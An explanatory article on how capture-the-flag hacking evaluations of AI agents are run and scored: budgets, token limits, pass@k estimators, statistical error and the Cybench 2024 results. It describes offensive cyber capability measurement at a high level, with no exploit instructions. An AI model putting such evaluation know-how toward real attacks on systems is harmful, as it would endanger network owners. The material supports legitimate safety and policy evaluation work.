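# Capture-the-flag evaluations of AI agents: budgets, pass@k and the comparison of results

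## What a capture-the-flag evaluation of an AI agent consists of

Capture the flag (CTF) is a kind of computer security competition in which participants solve puzzles, each of which reveals a secret string of text, the flag, when solved. Universities, companies and hacker conferences run these competitions for teaching, recruitment and sport; the one at the DEF CON conference dates back to 1996. More recently, researchers have given the same puzzles to AI agents, which are language models with software that lets them act in a computer environment. AI developers and government institutes use the results to judge how good an agent is at hacking. Evaluators usually report the result as a single percentage, which depends on the model and also on how long they let the agent work and how often it could start again or submit another answer.

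### The competition and the flag

*CTF Events* (Janse van Rensburg and Baker, 2021), a survey for the European Union's cybersecurity agency, describes two main capture-the-flag formats. In an Attack-Defence competition, teams try to take and keep control of target machines. In the more common Jeopardy format, organisers write stand-alone challenges, and teams solve them for points in roughly any order. Tests of AI agents mostly use the Jeopardy format, since a challenge can run on its own, with no opponent.

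A challenge consists of some files to download, a remote server to connect to, or both. Most challenges fall into one of six categories:

- web: finding a flaw in a website or web application
- cryptography: breaking an encrypted message or a faulty encryption scheme
- reverse engineering: working out what a compiled program does without its source code
- binary exploitation (often "pwn"): attacking a running program, usually over a network
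- forensics: recovering information from unfamiliar or damaged data, such as a corrupted file or a recording of network traffic
- miscellaneous: everything else, often lighter puzzles for beginners

All of these can be checked in the same way, using the flag. Organisers usually publish a fixed opening and closing for every flag in the competition, so that contestants recognise one when they see it. A computer compares the string with the right answer, so nobody has to judge the quality of a solution. Janse van Rensburg and Baker point out that contestants can't guess a random string, but if the flag is a phrase or a pun, they can sometimes recover half of it and infer the rest.

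### One attempt from start to end

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 40 challenges from four professional-level competitions, is a good model of how capture-the-flag evaluations are structured. Each challenge has a written description of the goal, a set of starter files, and a program that checks the answer. Some files are on the agent's own machine, and others run on separate servers that the agent can reach only over the network. In one example, the agent can study a local copy of the server's code that contains a dummy flag, while the real flag is on the server. Zhang, Perry and colleagues also wrote a solution script for every challenge and ran it automatically to check that the challenge could be solved. Many published challenges no longer build or have no working solution, and every agent scores zero on a broken challenge.

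An attempt starts in a fresh environment. In Cybench, this is a container running Kali Linux, a version of Linux that comes with security tools. The container isolates the agent's actions from other systems. The agent then works in a loop. The model reads the agent's memory, which at first holds only the task description, and writes a response containing an action, in this case a Linux command. The software runs the command and returns its output, called the observation. It then adds the response and the observation to the memory, and the next step begins.

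The agent's memory and environment both carry over from one step to the next, but the environment can keep changes that are no longer in the memory. The Cybench agent kept only the task description and its last three responses and observations in memory. A file it wrote at the second step would still be on the disk at the twelfth, but its memory might no longer include any record of the file.

The loop ends when the agent submits an answer or reaches a limit. The checking program compares the answer with the key and gives 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Cybench also gave a 1 if the real flag appeared in an observation, even if the agent never submitted it, though other evaluators might be stricter.

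A score reflects the combination of a model, a scaffold and an environment, so a result listed only by the model's name leaves out two of the three. The model is a language model, which takes in text and produces text. The scaffold is the software around it: the prompts, tools, memory and stopping rules. The environment is the machines, the programs installed on them, and the network access. Zhang and colleagues ran the same two models in four different scaffolds. The standard scaffold had the model write a reflection, a plan and its reasoning before each action, while a stripped-down version asked only for the action. A third gave the model a fuller terminal, and the fourth added web search.

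### Attempts and submissions

An attempt is one independent run at a challenge from a fresh start. A submission is one candidate flag, and a single attempt may allow several. The literature uses "attempt" for both. In their scaffold comparison, Zhang and colleagues gave agents "3 attempts", meaning three separate runs, and kept the best. *Capture the Flags* (2026), a study of how agents cope with altered versions of existing challenges, also gave agents three attempts, but these were three submissions within one run. Each agent had five runs per challenge, so it could submit up to fifteen candidate flags.

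A fresh start helps an agent that has gone down a wrong path, because the next run may happen to take a better one. A further submission helps an agent that has found something that looks like a flag but isn't, such as the dummy in the local files. In the original Cybench agent, submitting an answer ended the run, so an agent that submitted the dummy would have failed the run. The version that *Capture the Flags* used is also called Cybench, but it allows two more tries.

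The feedback an agent gets after a wrong submission also matters. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) distinguishes between telling the agent only that its answer has been saved, which leaves it to judge whether it is finished, and telling it whether the answer is right. The second is natural for a CTF, since the scoring system in a real competition also rejects wrong flags. If the flag is random, extra submissions barely improve the agent's chance of guessing it, but hundreds of tries might help if the flag is a guessable phrase.

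### What the limits count

Without a limit, an agent can keep working indefinitely on a challenge it has no hope of solving. Evaluators therefore set a budget, the most that one attempt may use. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, publishes a widely used evaluation program called Inspect. *Setting Limits*, a page of Inspect's documentation, shows that a budget can limit many different things.

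A step limit caps the number of calls to the model (Cybench allowed fifteen in its main runs). It doesn't depend on how much the model does in each step, so a model that puts ten commands in one script gets further than one that issues them one at a time. A message limit counts every message in the conversation, including tool results. If each step produces one response and one tool result, a limit of fifty messages allows about twenty-five steps.

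A time limit measures elapsed time, including any time the agent spends waiting for a busy model provider. Inspect offers a separate limit on working time that excludes most of this waiting. A cost limit caps spending in dollars, which the software calculates from the tokens used and a price list. The same dollar limit allows fewer steps with a more expensive model, and a price cut allows more steps even if the limit stays the same. A submission limit caps the number of candidate flags the agent can submit.

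Token limits need more care because the same text can be counted many times. Tokens are the fragments of text, often a word or part of one, that models read and write. The model rereads its memory at every step, so if the scaffold keeps the full history, earlier text counts as input again each time. If each step adds 1,000 tokens to the conversation, half written by the model and half printed by the commands it runs, then after n steps the model has read 1,000 × n(n − 1)/2 tokens, ignoring the task description. For 100 steps, that is 4.95 million tokens of input, compared with 50,000 tokens of output.

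Evaluators differ over which of these tokens to count. By default Inspect counts everything. It can also count output alone, which includes reasoning tokens, the text that a model writes for itself before it answers, or it can apply a formula; one example in the documentation counts a tenth of the input plus all the output. Then there are cached tokens, input that the provider has stored from an earlier call and can process more cheaply. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), a study of agents outside security, counts them at a tenth of the rate for other input, and counts output double. Applied to the imaginary attempt of 100 steps, with every repeated token coming from the cache, the four rules give these totals:

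| What the limit counts | Total for the same attempt |
|---|---|
| All tokens | 5,000,000 |
| Output only, reasoning included | 50,000 |
| A tenth of input, plus output | 545,000 |
| Output doubled, cached input at a tenth, other input in full | about 684,000 |

So a budget of "500,000 tokens" would stop this agent less than a third of the way through under the first rule and would not stop it at all under the second. The total also depends on the scaffold. An agent that kept only its last three steps in context, as Cybench's did, would read fewer than 300,000 tokens over the same hundred steps. McFadyen and colleagues state that they count input, output and reasoning tokens.

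These limits apply to the whole attempt, which ends when it reaches any one of them. Evaluators often add smaller limits within the attempt, such as a cap on the text a model may produce in one call or a timeout of a few minutes on each command. When a limit ends the attempt, Inspect scores whatever the agent has produced, which nearly always means a zero. An agent that submits a wrong answer with plenty of budget left also gets a zero, so readers can't tell the two kinds of failure apart unless the evaluators report how failed attempts ended.

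### Three purposes and the settings they favour

The right budget depends on what the evaluation is for. Hamin and Edelman write in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, a post from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, that evaluators compare models, track trends in capability and inform decisions. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) attributes much of the confusion about benchmarks to treating different objectives as interchangeable.

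An evaluation meant to rank models would naturally give every model the same challenges, scaffold, limits and number of attempts. The budget can be modest, since the evaluator may have to pay to run many models. The comparison should also include cost, because someone choosing a model will have to pay for it. Princeton University's leaderboard page for *Cybench* lists a dollar cost and a number of runs beside each agent's accuracy. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) go further and compare security agents at fixed levels of cost because, they argue, every step and query uses up budget in daily security work.

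*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, recommends always scoring answers the same way for every model. It does not necessarily recommend using the same prompts and settings, because a prompt that suits a model badly reveals little about what that model could do with a better one. The guidance covers automated tests in general and leaves issues specific to agents to other documents, but this problem is if anything worse for agents, because their scaffolds have many more parts to get wrong. Even "equal budgets" is ambiguous, since two models given the same number of steps may use very different numbers of tokens, and two given the same number of dollars may differ in both steps and tokens.

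Comparing this year's models with last year's requires settings that stay the same over time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* tracks the length of the security tasks that models can complete on their own. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* reports that the institute caps models at 2.5 million tokens to keep those results comparable. A fixed cap keeps the series consistent, but if newer models make better use of long runs, it hides some of their progress. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing generations at matched budgets across a wide shared range. In practice, that means plotting each model's solve rate against the budget, which gives a capability curve, and comparing whole curves instead of single points, though this costs much more.

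The last purpose is to estimate the most that a model could do, usually to inform a decision about whether to release it. Companies and governments base such decisions partly on evaluations, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes. A tight budget can make the estimate too low. If the agent fails because it ran out of tokens, the developer may conclude that the model is harmless, when an attacker who could pay for more tokens would succeed with it. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security company Irregular, argues that policymakers need estimates of the most a model can do rather than a score at one fixed budget.

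*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's safety framework, which calls for the highest system settings, the best available scaffolds, and a version of the model that rarely refuses requests on safety grounds. It also makes sense to allow several attempts per challenge, since an attacker who can try ten times may need to succeed only once. Pass@k is the expected share of challenges solved at least once in k attempts. Evaluators who adjust a scaffold until it does well on particular challenges, and then report the score on those same challenges, will overstate what the agent can do elsewhere. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science therefore advises them to tune on one set of challenges and report results on another.

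Even after such efforts, the developer's framework treats the result as a lower bound, because scaffolds keep improving after the test. The high end of the curve bears on the risk from attackers with ample resources, but McFadyen and colleagues point out that the low end matters too, because it indicates what people with very little money could do with the same model.

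## How pass@k turns repeated attempts into one score

Language models choose their words partly at random, so an agent can fail a challenge in one attempt and solve it in the next. Evaluators who run several attempts per challenge often combine the results with pass@k, which counts a challenge as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds. The metric comes from research on models that write computer programs, and evaluators of agents still calculate it with a formula published in 2021.

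### The estimator in the Codex paper

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) introduced Codex, an OpenAI model trained to write code, in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. They tested Codex on 164 hand-written programming problems and counted a program as correct if it passed all the automatic checks, called unit tests, for its problem. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems when it wrote one program for each, and 70.2% when it wrote 100 for each and at least one had to be correct.

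Earlier researchers had calculated pass@k by generating k programs for each problem and counting the problem as solved if any of them worked. The result depends heavily on luck, because each problem counts only as solved or unsolved. Chen and colleagues instead generated more than k programs per problem (200, for values of k up to 100) and used the extra ones to make the estimate less variable.

Suppose an agent makes n attempts at a challenge and c of them succeed. Now draw k of the n attempts at random, without putting any back. There are C(n, k) possible draws, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. A draw contains no success only if all k attempts come from the n − c failures, which happens in C(n − c, k) of the draws. The share of draws with at least one success is therefore

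pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

If fewer than k attempts failed, every draw of k attempts contains a success and the estimate is 1. For k = 1, the formula reduces to c/n, the fraction of attempts that succeeded. The evaluator calculates the estimate for each challenge and averages the results.

This estimator is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the experiment would equal the true value. If the agent succeeds in each independent attempt with probability p, any draw of k attempts contains no success with probability (1 − p)^k. The expected share of draws with no success is therefore also (1 − p)^k, so the estimator's average is 1 − (1 − p)^k, which is the true pass@k.

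Chen and colleagues show that skipping the counting and putting the observed success rate into that last expression, as 1 − (1 − c/n)^k, gives answers that are too low on average. The observed rate is right on average, but the curve flattens as p rises, so a lucky result raises the estimate less than an equally unlucky one lowers it.

If an agent has a 50% chance of success on each attempt, its true pass@2 is 75%. An evaluator who estimates this from two attempts will see no successes a quarter of the time, one success half the time and two successes a quarter of the time. The shortcut gives 0%, 75% and 100% in these cases, which averages 62.5%. The unbiased formula gives 0%, 100% and 100%, which averages 75%. With ten attempts the shortcut would average 72.5%, so two evaluators using it on the same agent would tend to get different scores just because one ran more attempts.

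### A worked example with sixteen attempts

OpenAI has used k = 12 in its system cards, the documents it publishes about new models. If an evaluator runs 16 attempts at a challenge, the estimates are as follows:

| Successes in 16 attempts | pass@1 | pass@12 | Biased shortcut for pass@12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 6.25% | 75% | 53.9% |
| 2 | 12.5% | 95% | 79.9% |
| 3 | 18.75% | 99.3% | 91.7% |
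| 4 | 25% | 99.9% | 96.8% |

A draw of 12 from 16 attempts leaves out four. If only one attempt succeeded, the draw misses it with probability 4/16, so it includes the success 75% of the time. If two attempts succeeded, the draw misses both with probability 4/16 × 3/15, or 5%.

When pass@12 is computed from 16 attempts, a challenge that the agent solved only once still adds three-quarters of a solve to the total. Successes after the second add almost nothing, so pass@12 is close to a count of the challenges that the agent solved at least once.

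The estimate is also very noisy when k is close to n. Suppose an agent has a one in 16 chance of solving a challenge on each attempt, so its true pass@12 is 53.9%. In 16 attempts, it would have no successes 36% of the time, one success 38% of the time and two or more 26% of the time. These outcomes would give estimates of 0%, 75% and at least 95% respectively, all more than 20 percentage points from the true value. The errors partly cancel out over a large benchmark, but less so over a few dozen challenges. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026), a paper on code written by agents, lists two assumptions behind the formula, that attempts are independent and that n is reasonably large relative to k.

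Some evaluations run no more than k attempts per challenge. *CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) tested agents in live competitions and reported pass@3 using the older yes-or-no method, counting a challenge as solved if any of up to three attempts was correct. Because the competitions were short, Lee and colleagues couldn't repeat the runs often enough to calculate reliable confidence intervals, and they advise reading their success rates as point estimates.

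### Equal averages, different agents

Two agents with the same pass@1 can have very different values of pass@k. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) compares model A, which has a 50% chance of solving each problem on each attempt, with model B, which always solves half the problems and never solves the others. Both have a pass@1 of 50%. A's pass@k rises to 87.5% with three attempts and above 99.9% with twelve, while B's stays at 50% for any number of attempts.

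Real agents fall somewhere between the two. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks. One agent, built on the model DeepSWE-preview, had a pass@1 of 34.4% and a pass@5 of 52.9%. If its chance had been 34.4% on every task, it would have solved about 88% of them within five attempts, so there must have been many tasks it almost never solved. A reader therefore needs the results for each challenge to convert a published pass@1 into pass@k, or the other way round.

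The best settings can also depend on k. Chen and colleagues varied the temperature, which controls how random a model's choices are. For one of their models, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, because a more varied set of programs is more likely to include a correct one. Tuning an agent for a high pass@k may therefore make each single attempt less likely to succeed.

### When one success is enough

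Chen and colleagues note that pass@k can also be read as the score of the best of k programs, picked by an oracle that already knows the unit tests. Programmers often have no such oracle, so Chen and colleagues also tried choosing without one, using a version of Codex with extra training. A single program was correct for 37.7% of problems, and at least one of 100 programs was correct for 77.5%. Picking the program to which the model gave the highest average probability solved only 44.5%, so most of the benefit of the extra programs depended on knowing which one worked.

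In a CTF, the flag confirms whether a solution is correct, so a contestant with twelve candidate solutions can find out which one is right. Real attackers can often check their attempts too, because they can tell whether they have got into a system or decrypted a file. This makes pass@k a better fit for hacking than for most tasks people give language models.

An attacker may not get k attempts. Someone studying a copy of a program on their own computer can start over as often as they like without being noticed. But a live system may lock an account after a few wrong passwords, crash, or alert a defender who then fixes the weakness. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that the pass@k formula is valid when earlier attempts leave the outside world unchanged for later ones. Evaluators meet this condition by resetting the environment, but the owner of a real target has no reason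 to do so. A high pass@12 is therefore a poor guide to an agent's chances against a closely watched network, and pass@1 may be a better one.

Failed attempts also cost money, and *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* counts them in the cost per success. If an attempt costs $2 and one in 16 succeeds, each flag costs $32 on average. Pass@12 also allows twelve times the spending of pass@1 when the limit per attempt is the same. AISI has studied whether that money would be better spent on one longer attempt in its tests with large token budgets.

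### Other ways of scoring repeated attempts

For some purposes, an agent has to succeed every time. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, a benchmark of customer service agents, proposed pass^k (pronounced "pass hat k"), the chance that all k attempts succeed. The reasoning is the same as for pass@k, except that all k attempts must come from the successes:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

An agent that succeeds in 15 of 16 attempts has a pass^12 of 25%. On τ-bench's retail tasks, GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of single attempts, but its pass^8 was about 25%. The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. Model A, with its 50% chance on every problem, beats model B by 87.5% to 50% on pass@3 but loses by 12.5% to 50% on pass^3. A company that wants an agent to check its systems every night would probably prefer B.

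Technical faults also affect the two measures differently. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark of agents that work in business software, ran 507 tasks 20 times each and counted system errors as failed attempts. An occasional outage hardly affects pass@k, because another attempt can still succeed, but pass^k requires all k attempts to succeed, so a single outage fails any set of attempts that includes it.

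"Best of n" usually means making n attempts and submitting one, so the score depends on who or what chooses it. If the chooser can check the flag, best of n is the same as pass@n. The term can also mean running the whole benchmark n times and reporting the best run, which gives a much lower score than pass@n. The best of ten full runs by the DeepSWE-preview agent solved 37.0% of the tasks, while its pass@5 was 52.9%, because no single run solved all the tasks that the agent solves only occasionally.

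Counting each submission within an attempt as a separate attempt would break the formula's assumption that attempts are independent. An attempt that ends with the correct flag adds one to c, no matter how many wrong flags came before it. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) describes as a category error a similar mix-up in programming, where n stands for the number of test cases that one program has to pass. McFadyen and colleagues allowed up to 999 submissions per attempt in their tests outside security and ran five attempts at each task, so n was five. The resulting pass@1 is legitimate, but it isn't comparable with a pass@1 from agents that had only one submission per attempt.

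### How much of the score is chance

On a benchmark of 40 challenges, such as Cybench, each solve is worth 2.5 percentage points. If an agent attempts each challenge once and solves 20, it scores 50%. The usual formula for the standard error, √(p(1 − p)/N), gives 7.9 points, and a 95% confidence interval extends about twice that far on either side, from 34.5% to 65.5%.

Even this may be too narrow. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that the usual formula works for benchmarks with thousands of questions but fails for those with fewer than a few hundred. In their simulations with 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time. The formula does worst when an agent solves almost none or almost all of the challenges. An agent that solves none of 40 gets a standard error of zero, which wrongly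 implies that its score is certain, and an agent that solves three gets an interval that starts below zero. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, an older method that handles extreme scores properly. The Wilson interval runs from 0% to 8.8% for no solves out of 40 and from 2.6% to 19.9% for three.

Running more attempts helps, but less than the number of results might suggest. Ten attempts at each of 40 challenges give 400 results, and using N = 400 in the formula reduces the standard error to 2.5 points. That would be about right for model A but far too small for model B, because B's other nine attempts at each challenge add no information after the first. B's results amount to only 40 pieces of evidence about how it would do on other challenges, so its standard error is still 7.9 points.

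The remedy is to group the results by challenge. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) brought clustered standard errors, an established statistical method, to the evaluation of language models. Bowyer and colleagues give the formula. Write y for the result of an attempt (1 or 0) and ȳ for the average over all N attempts. Then

SE(clustered)² = SE² + (1/N²) × the sum of (yᵢ − ȳ)(yⱼ − ȳ) over all ordered pairs of different attempts at the same challenge

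If attempts at the same challenge tend to succeed or fail together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. For model B, each of the 3,600 products is 0.25, which brings the standard error back to 7.9 points. When every challenge has the same number of attempts, a simpler method gives the same answer. It calculates the success rate for each challenge and treats the 40 rates as the data. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for these calculations, cites Miller for the finding that clustered standard errors can be more than three times as large as naive ones. Bowyer and colleagues found that even clustered standard errors give intervals that are too narrow when there are few challenges.

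All this assumes that the evaluator wants to know about challenges outside the benchmark. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a 2026 report from the US standards institute, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy" on the questions in the test from "generalized accuracy" on the wider population of similar questions. Model B's benchmark accuracy is 50% with no uncertainty, since it always solves the same 20 challenges, but its generalized accuracy could easily be 40% or 60%. More attempts per challenge can make the estimate of benchmark accuracy as precise as the evaluator likes, but an equally precise estimate of generalized accuracy requires more challenges.

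Repeated runs show how much a score varies when nothing in the test has changed. Bjarnason and colleagues ran each of their setups ten times on the same 500 tasks, and each setup's lowest and highest scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the temperature to zero, which in theory makes a model deterministic, did not remove the variation. They warn that a reported improvement of two or three points may be noise. The standard deviation between runs was often around 1.5 points. With the same randomness per task, it would be about 5 points on 40 challenges, or two solves. A joint exercise by several governments has looked at how many repeats are enough in practice.

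Comparing two agents on the same challenges is easier than measuring either one alone, because the difficulty of the challenges affects both. Suppose one agent solves 20 of 40 challenges and another solves the same 20 plus four more. If the evaluator treats the results as separate samples, the ten-point gap has a standard error of about 11 points. If the evaluator looks at the difference on each challenge instead, the standard error falls to about 5 points. The gap is then about twice its standard error, but it is still weak evidence of a real difference because it rests on only four challenges. If the agents were equally good, all four would favour the same agent one time in eight.

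### What critics propose instead

Dragoi and colleagues object that pass@k approaches 100% as k grows, provided the agent has any chance of solving each problem. One set of mathematics problems had only 30 possible answers, and a model given 8,192 tries at each problem got them all right. Random flags make such guessing hopeless in a CTF, so the objection is weaker there. But with a large k, an agent still gets credit for solutions it finds very rarely.

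Their alternative, Cover@τ, is the share of problems that a model solves with a success rate of at least τ. At τ = 0.2, model A scores 100% and model B 50%. At τ = 0.8, A scores 0% and B still scores 50%. Dragoi and colleagues prove that pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all values of τ, with weights k(1 − τ)^(k − 1). For k = 1 the weights are equal. For k = 12, about 93% of the weight falls on values of τ below 0.2, so pass@12 contains very little information about reliability.

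Pass@1 and Cover@τ, the share of problems solved at least a fraction τ of the time, can rank real models differently. When Dragoi and colleagues compared ways of training the same model on mathematics, one method gave a slightly higher pass@1 than another (59.7% against 58.6%) but a smaller share of problems solved at least 80% of the time (48.7% against 56.3%). However, Cover@τ requires a good estimate of the success rate on every problem. With five attempts per challenge, an agent whose true success rate is 70% will often succeed at least four times and be wrongly counted as meeting an 80% threshold.

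Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025) focus on unstable rankings in *Don't Pass@k*. They argue that pass@k has high variance when k is close to the number of attempts, and that its uncertainty has no simple formula. They propose replacing it with a Bayesian estimate of the success rate and an interval around it, and declaring no winner when two models' intervals overlap. They tested 11 models on problems from four mathematics competitions and counted how many attempts per problem each method needed to settle on the final ranking. In two of the competitions, pass@k needed about 70 and 49 attempts on average, compared with 44 and 27 for the Bayesian method. In the other two, pass@k often failed to settle within the 80 attempts available.

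That comparison favours their method somewhat, because the "final ranking" was the order of the models by average success rate. An evaluator who wants to know what a model can do at least once in ten tries needs a different ranking. The simplest version of the method also overstates low scores. It starts by treating every success rate as equally likely, which makes the estimate for each question (c + 1)/(n + 2), so an agent that failed all five attempts at every challenge would score 14%. This doesn't change the order of the models, but it would be a misleading figure to publish for hard challenges that no agent can solve.

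Bjarnason and colleagues recommend estimating pass@1 from several runs and reporting it with pass@k as an optimistic bound and pass^k as a pessimistic one. They also recommend calculating in advance how many runs are needed to detect a difference of the expected size. For the DeepSWE-preview agent with k = 5, pass@1 was 34.4%, pass@5 was 52.9% and pass^5 was 15.5%. Their proposal seems the most practical one for CTFs, because the three figures measure different things and an evaluator can calculate them all from the same attempts. If the evaluator also publishes the number of attempts and successes for each challenge, readers can calculate whichever measure they need.

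## Cybench in 2024: a limit of fifteen steps

Zhang and colleagues released Cybench, a public set of 40 challenges, in August 2024. It was harder than earlier public benchmarks, which drew on competitions for school and university students. OpenAI and AISI were already testing models on professional-level challenges, but they kept those tests private. The best model of the time solved seven of the 40 Cybench challenges. Other evaluators have since reused the challenges with different limits, and the strongest models of 2026 have saturated the benchmark.

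Of the 40 challenges, 17 come from a 2024 competition by the training company Hack The Box, 12 from two years of SekaiCTF, nine from GlacierCTF and two from a government competition in Hong Kong. Sixteen challenges test cryptography and only two test binary exploitation, so skill in cryptography counts for much more in the total score.

### First solve time as a measure of difficulty

Zhang and colleagues measured a challenge's difficulty by its first solve time, which is how long the first human team took to solve it in the original competition. The alternative was to use points, but organisers often set these in advance, which amounts to guessing the difficulty. Teams have a reason to hurry, because being first brings extra points, prizes or prestige. First solve times in Cybench range from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes and are spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale.

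First solve time predicted the 2024 results well. Without hints, the models between them solved 73% of the challenges with a first solve time of up to 11 minutes, and none with a longer one. In *BRIDGE*, Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) estimated each challenge's difficulty from which models had solved it, used other benchmarks to convert the estimates into human time, and found good agreement with the human times available for Cybench. They had to leave out every challenge that no model had solved, so they couldn't check the hardest ones.

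The match is looser in Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which tested four open models. Three of them had a higher solve rate on the "hard" challenges than on the "medium" ones, even though the labels are based on human solving speed. Each of those three solved only one of the eight hard challenges, so this is weak evidence.

A bigger problem is that the times from different competitions don't measure quite the same thing. Zhang and colleagues had to reconstruct them from whatever records existed:

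- For Hack The Box, they took the eight teams that solved everything and counted from the start of the competition to the earliest solve among them. If those teams worked on other challenges first, the figure includes that time too. It also misses any faster team outside the eight.
- For GlacierCTF, they used automatic announcements of each first solve, again counting from the start of the competition.
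- For SekaiCTF, they also had automatic announcements, but the organisers released challenges in waves, so they counted from each challenge's release.
- For Hong Kong, they relied on messages that the organisers posted by hand. One message came 4 hours and 52 minutes into the competition. Zhang and colleagues assumed that the challenge, which the organisers had rated easy, belonged to a wave released at the four-hour mark, and recorded 52 minutes.

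The fastest team's time also depends on how many teams entered. Nearly 4,500 teams entered the Hack The Box competition and about 830 entered GlacierCTF, and the fastest of 4,500 teams will usually be quicker than the fastest of 830.

These details matter when evaluators convert results into a time horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds, say, half the time. Peters (2025), in *ai task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, used Cybench's first solve times as the main reference for estimating human times on other challenges, and found a horizon of six minutes for the best models of mid-2025. Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, put it at about an hour, using a Hack The Box competition held that spring. They timed participants from opening a challenge to submitting the flag, and used the median participant's time.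 The agents and challenges also differed, so the method of timing humans explains only part of the gap. Peters accepts that first solve times reflect the fastest group, often a team working in parallel, and that this may be a significant reason his horizons were so short.

Some evaluators now rely on experts instead. AISI estimates how long a security expert would need for each of its tasks and warns that AI still struggles with some tasks that people finish quickly. A 2026 study by the firm Lyptus Research, described in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, involved ten security professionals. It found that two leading models, with two million tokens each, had a 50% chance of solving tasks that take an expert about three hours.

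### The original protocol

Zhang and colleagues ran each model in two modes, one without hints and one with a series of guiding questions called subtasks. The settings were:

| Setting | Without hints | With subtasks |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per challenge | 1 | 1 |
| Steps | 15 | 5 per subtask |
| Submissions | 1, which ends the attempt | 1 per subtask |
| Input tokens per call | 6,000 | 6,000 |
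| Output tokens per call | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Memory | Task description and last three exchanges | Same |

Without hints, an agent could use at most 120,000 tokens on a challenge (15 steps of up to 8,000 tokens each), about a twentieth of the 2.5 million that AISI allows in its trend series.

OpenAI's o1-preview often returned an empty response when it was limited to 2,000 output tokens per step, presumably because it used them all on reasoning before it reached an answer. Zhang and colleagues raised its limit to 32,768, which allowed it up to 491,520 output tokens over 15 steps, compared with 30,000 for every other model.

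This makes a comparison at "15 steps each" less equal than it looks. Without hints, o1-preview solved only four challenges, so the extra tokens didn't help it much there. It came first on the subtasks, with 80 correct answers out of 171 against 75 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the extra room for reasoning may explain some of that small lead. But limiting o1-preview to 2,000 tokens would not have been much fairer, because its score would then have depended mostly on how often it ran out of tokens.

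### What a step limit does

Under a step limit, a long command counts the same as a trivial one. The Cybench scaffold accepted only one command per response, but that command could contain a whole script.

The limit also ends slow approaches early. In one run at Cybench's hardest challenge, the agent logged 13 commands it had used to look for the challenge's server and try to connect to it. That left at most two of its 15 steps for the puzzle. A run like this scores zero, and so does a run in which the agent understood the puzzle but needed one more step.

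But more steps don't always help. In *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?*, Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues (2026) allowed 60 steps and found that agents made most of their progress in the first 20, then tended to get lost, repeat failing commands or start over. Meta limited each attempt to 15 minutes after seeing that its models almost never succeeded after that. Both studies tested open or fairly cheap models, and stronger ones may make better use of a long run.

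Al-Kaswan and colleagues' 60 steps also cannot be compared directly with Cybench's 15, because their scaffold let the model write short Python programs that sent several commands to the terminal in a single step.

### Three scores for the same agent

Cybench's 171 subtasks are short questions that lead towards the flag, about four per challenge. The last one always asks for the flag itself. They give three different scores:

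- unguided: the share of challenges solved without seeing the questions
- subtask-guided: the share of challenges in which the agent, after working through the earlier questions, answers the last one correctly
- subtask: the share of all the questions answered correctly

On one of the Hong Kong challenges, OpenAI's GPT-4o never succeeded without hints. When given the five subtask questions, it answered four correctly, including the last, so it scores 0 unguided, 1 subtask-guided and 80% on subtasks. Across the whole benchmark, GPT-4o solved five challenges unguided (12.5%) and seven with guidance (17.5%), and it answered 49 of the 171 subtask questions (28.7%).

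| Model | Unguided | Subtask-guided | Subtask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.5% | 15.0% | 43.9% |
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 17.5% | 28.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 10.0% | 12.5% | 36.8% |
| o1-preview | 10.0% | 10.0% | 46.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B Instruct | 7.5% | 15.0% | 20.5% |
| Mixtral 8x22B Instruct | 7.5% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7.5% | 5.0% | 11.7% |
| Llama 3 70B Chat | 5.0% | 7.5% | 8.2% |

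A different model ranks first on each score. The gaps in the first two columns are small, given that one challenge is worth 2.5 points and each agent had a single attempt. Claude 3.5 Sonnet even solved one fewer challenge with guidance than without it.

Guidance also came with a larger budget. With five subtasks, the agent had up to 25 steps instead of 15, although it could use only five of them on the final question. A model that did better with guidance may have benefited from the questions, the extra steps or both.

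GPT-4o's subtask score is low partly because it left many questions unanswered. It submitted answers to 49% of all questions, compared with 65% for Claude 3 Opus. When they did answer, the two were right about equally often (58% and 57%). A question counts as wrong if the agent runs out of steps before answering it.

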